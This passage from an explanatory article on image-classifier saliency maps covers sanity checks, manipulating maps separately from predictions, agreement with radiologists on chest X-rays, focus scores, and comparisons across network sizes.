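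The plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients at every ReLU, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network.

With random weights, the signs of the Integrated Gradients values were scrambled, but the outline of a bird in the photograph remained visible. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets a value of zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of a bright object on a dark background still shows in the map. Someone looking only at absolute values could mistake this shape for something the network had learned.

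The architecture alone can also produce a convincing saliency map. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network that applies a single random 3 × 3 filter, passes the results through ReLU units and adds up their outputs. The gradient at a pixel depends on which of the nine nearby units are on. In an even area of the image, the same units are on everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The gradient changes at edges, so the map shows the edges of objects even though the network is untrained.

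Later work questioned how much can be learned about a method from these tests. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted that object and gave visibly different maps for a random network.

Passing the tests of Adebayo and colleagues shows that a map depends on the network's weights, but not that it marks the pixels that matter most. The plain gradient passed, yet its brightest pixels were the less useful ones for Shah and colleagues' standard ResNets.

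Another test reveals an image piece by piece, in the order given by the map, and records how quickly the network's prediction recovers. In *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging*, Grad-CAM scored 0.594 on this test with chest X-rays, lower than a random mask (0.683), although its maps looked more focused than those of several other methods. The paper recommends caution with the measure, but the low score could also mean that the focused maps left out much of what the network used.

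### Changing the map but not the prediction

An attacker can target the saliency map instead of the label. Adebayo et al. cite Ghorbani et al. and Kindermans et al., who showed how to manipulate maps in unintended ways.

Bends in a ReLU network make this possible. The two-pixel network that gave four different saliency maps of one image is a simple example:

F(x) = 4x₁ − 4·max(0, x₁ − 1) + x₂ − 3.

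At (0.99, 2), F is 2.96 and the gradient is (4, 1), so the first pixel is the brightest in the map. At (1.01, 2), F is 3.00 and the gradient is (0, 1), so the first pixel is black. Raising the first pixel's input brightness by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 10, reverses the order of the pixels in the map but raises the score by only 0.04.

Someone who controls the network can do this without changing the image, by adding the same function of the pixels to every logit.

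Rodriguez and colleagues designed their attack to change the predicted label. It hardly changed the five-layer network's saliency maps, but an attack designed to change the maps might have done so easily.

### Comparisons with radiologists

Many studies check medical saliency maps against regions that radiologists have marked. The CheXlocalize data set, for example, has outlines of ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays from Stanford Hospital. According to *Beyond Diagnosis* (2025), three other radiologists marked the same images as a human benchmark. A common measure is the hit rate, the share of findings for which the brightest point of the map (or, for the benchmark, the point a radiologist chose) falls inside the outline.

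In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and tested their Grad-CAM maps on X-rays from the NIH and other hospitals. The table shows hit rates in per cent.

| X-rays | Findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 | Radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
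| Stanford, with human benchmark | 520 | 57.5 | 38.1 | 88.8 |
| Stanford, all marked findings | 827 | 54.1 | 36.8 | – |
| NIH | 191 | 48.7 | 18.8 | – |
| Two hospitals in Hanoi | 1,243 | 32.7 | 22.4 | – |

DenseNet-121's maps hit more often than those of ViT-B/16, a vision transformer with about twelve times as many weights. This is poor evidence about the effect of size, because the networks also differ in design and Grad-CAM worked badly for the transformer, agreeing only weakly with two other methods.

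The hit rate also varied greatly between diseases. DenseNet-121's maps hit 96.4% of enlarged hearts in the NIH images but only 5.3% of thickened lung linings in the Hanoi images. The heart is large and always in about the same place, so a map can hit it without reflecting anything specific to the patient.

Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, measured how much of the agreement comes from position alone. Qiu turned each map into a box, then moved the box elsewhere, for instance to the centre of the image, without changing its size. By a loose measure of overlap, a box in a fixed position found every enlarged heart. Grad-CAM and a closely related method beat the moved boxes on only two to four of seven findings in one data set and two of eight in another. Radiologists beat the moved boxes on four to seven, so the test is hard but possible to pass.

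A map can also agree with radiologists without showing what the network relies on. Qiu combined a classifier's map with a second map, which marked patches that looked unusual compared with other patients' X-rays. The combined map overlapped better with the radiologists' boxes at strict thresholds, but it was the worst of three methods at showing which parts of the image changed the classifier's score when covered.

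A low score for agreement with radiologists' outlines can also be misleading. *MedicalPatchNet*, which proposes a classifier that scores each patch of an X-ray separately, points out that radiologists outline the whole of an enlarged heart, while a network may need only its edges. A map that marks only the edges would then be accurate but score low.

Chapagai and colleagues also tested whether a plausible map means that the network is right, by measuring how strongly each map concentrated on the chest. If it does, the map of a randomly chosen correct finding should be more concentrated than that of a randomly chosen false one more than half the time. For DenseNet-121, this happened 48.4% of the time at the NIH, 48.7% at Stanford and 61.8% in Hanoi. The network's confidence was higher for the correct finding 64.6%, 60.7% and 68.5% of the time. The test used the whole chest as the region, so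 concentration on the lesion itself might still work better.

### From the lesion to robustness

A map that correctly shows reliance on the lesion still does not show which feature of the lesion the network uses. Suppose a lesion covers 100 pixels, with brightness from 0 to 1, and two linear classifiers ignore everything else. Classifier A subtracts 0.5 from the lesion's average brightness. The average is 0.6 in diseased tissue and 0.4 in healthy tissue, so F is 0.1 or −0.1. Classifier B detects a faint chequered texture. It adds half the pixels, subtracts the other half and divides by 100, which gives 0.01 for diseased tissue and −0.01 for healthy tissue.

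Every lesion pixel has a weight of size 0.01 in both classifiers. Their saliency maps show absolute values, so they are identical and highlight only the lesion. But an attack with ε = 8/255 can shift either score by 0.031, which changes all of B's labels and none of A's. The lesion's brightness is a robust feature and its texture is not, although both occupy the same pixels.

A focused saliency map does not by itself make an attack weaker. For a nearly linear classifier, each pixel's share of the total saliency in a map of F is also its share of the attack's effect on F. Moving saliency from the background to the lesion changes which pixels the attack uses to lower F, but F falls just as far unless the total saliency also shrinks.

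Perturbing only the pixels outside the lesion would test the explanation directly. If ResNet-50 is vulnerable because it relies on areas unrelated to the disease, this attack should fool it almost as often as perturbing the whole X-ray, and the five-layer network should withstand it much better. Rodriguez and colleagues perturbed whole images, so their results don't show how much each area contributed to the attacks' success.

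### Scoring how focused a map is

A comparison of focus between two networks needs a number for each map. *Score-CAM* (2019) used the share of the saliency inside a box around the object, but noted that photographs filled by the object are unsuitable for this, since almost any map would score well on them. Dividing by the size of the region corrects for that:

outline score = (share of the saliency inside the outline) / (outline's share of the image).

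Chapagai and colleagues used this formula with the whole chest as the region. A test of focus should use an expert's outline of the lesion instead.

Suppose the outline covers 10% of an X-ray. If 40% of one network's saliency falls inside it, that network scores 40/10 = 4. Another network with 15% inside scores 1.5. An evenly bright map scores 1, and a map entirely inside the outline scores 10, the maximum. The maximum depends on the size of the outline, so both networks have to be scored on the same images.

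The usual way of displaying maps can reverse this result. Software often divides each map by its own maximum, so that the brightest pixel is always white. Suppose the image has 100 pixels, ten of them in the outline, and each map's values add up to 100:

| | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Values inside the outline | 4 for each of ten pixels | 6 for one pixel, 1 for each of nine |
| Values outside the outline | 40 for one pixel, 0.22 for each of 89 | 0.94 for each of 90 pixels |
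| Outline score | 4 | 1.5 |
| Lesion brightness after rescaling | 0.10 | 1.00 for one pixel, 0.17 for the rest |
| Background brightness after rescaling | 1.00 for one pixel, 0.01 for the rest | 0.16 |

On the page, map A looks like a single white dot in the wrong place, while map B's white dot is on the lesion. B also does better on the hit rate, which depends only on the brightest point. Rescaling doesn't change the outline score, because dividing every pixel by the same number leaves each pixel's share of the total unchanged.

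Choosing a few images by eye can also reverse the apparent result. If network A has the higher outline score on 70% of images, network B will still score higher on a single random image 30% of the time, and on at least two of three random images 22% of the time. Someone choosing from 100 images would have about 30 on which B scores higher, more than enough for a figure like Rodriguez's, which shows one image per network.

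A sound comparison would use every outlined image that both networks classify correctly, and report the difference in score for each image and the average difference. It would also score each map against the outline from an image of another patient with the same disease. If that score is just as high, the map shows only where the disease usually appears. The comparison would also include several trained copies of each network. *Balancing misclassification errors in image-based inference using problem domain semantics* reports that the overlap between maps and experts' markings varied substantially between copies that differed only in their random starting weights.

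### Maps from networks of different sizes

Few studies have compared maps across network sizes with a numerical score. In the most extensive, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) compared 11 networks on three data sets: chest X-rays with COVID-19 infections, photographs of pets, and chest X-rays with air around a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). For one of their scores, they took as many of the map's brightest pixels as the expert's outline contained and calculated the share that fell inside it. A random map would score about the same as the fraction of the image that the outline covers.

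The table gives this score for plain gradient maps of the seven networks they trained from random weights, averaged over three runs.

| Network | Weights (millions) | COVID-19 | Pets | Pneumothorax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 | 0.283 | 0.337 | 0.024 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.3 | 0.290 | 0.341 | 0.022 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.5 | 0.288 | 0.331 | 0.020 |
| ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 0.286 | 0.345 | 0.020 |
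| DenseNet-121 | 6.9 | 0.283 | 0.352 | 0.033 |
| DenseNet-169 | 12.5 | 0.296 | 0.351 | 0.033 |
| DenseNet-201 | 18.1 | 0.265 | 0.356 | 0.028 |
| Random map | – | 0.181 | 0.297 | 0.014 |

Network size makes little difference to these scores. On COVID-19 X-rays, ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 both score about 1.6 times chance. On pneumothorax, the smaller networks score slightly higher, but even in the best map only 3.3% of the brightest pixels fall on the affected area. Most of these networks still classified pneumothorax fairly well.

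Across all networks, methods and scores, Cedro and Chlebus ran 90 tests for an effect of network size. They found a significant difference in 42, and the largest network came first in 11 of those. They conclude that larger networks do not reliably give better explanations. The results do not support the view that smaller networks have more focused maps either. Each test compared two, three or four networks, so the largest would come first between 25% and 50% of the time by chance, and it came first in 26% of the tests with a significant difference. Most of the differences were also very small.

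The smallest ResNet in this study has 18 layers, so the study does not cover the step from five layers to eight, where robustness on X-rays fell most. Cedro and Chlebus did not attack any of the networks and left the link between their scores and adversarial robustness to future work.
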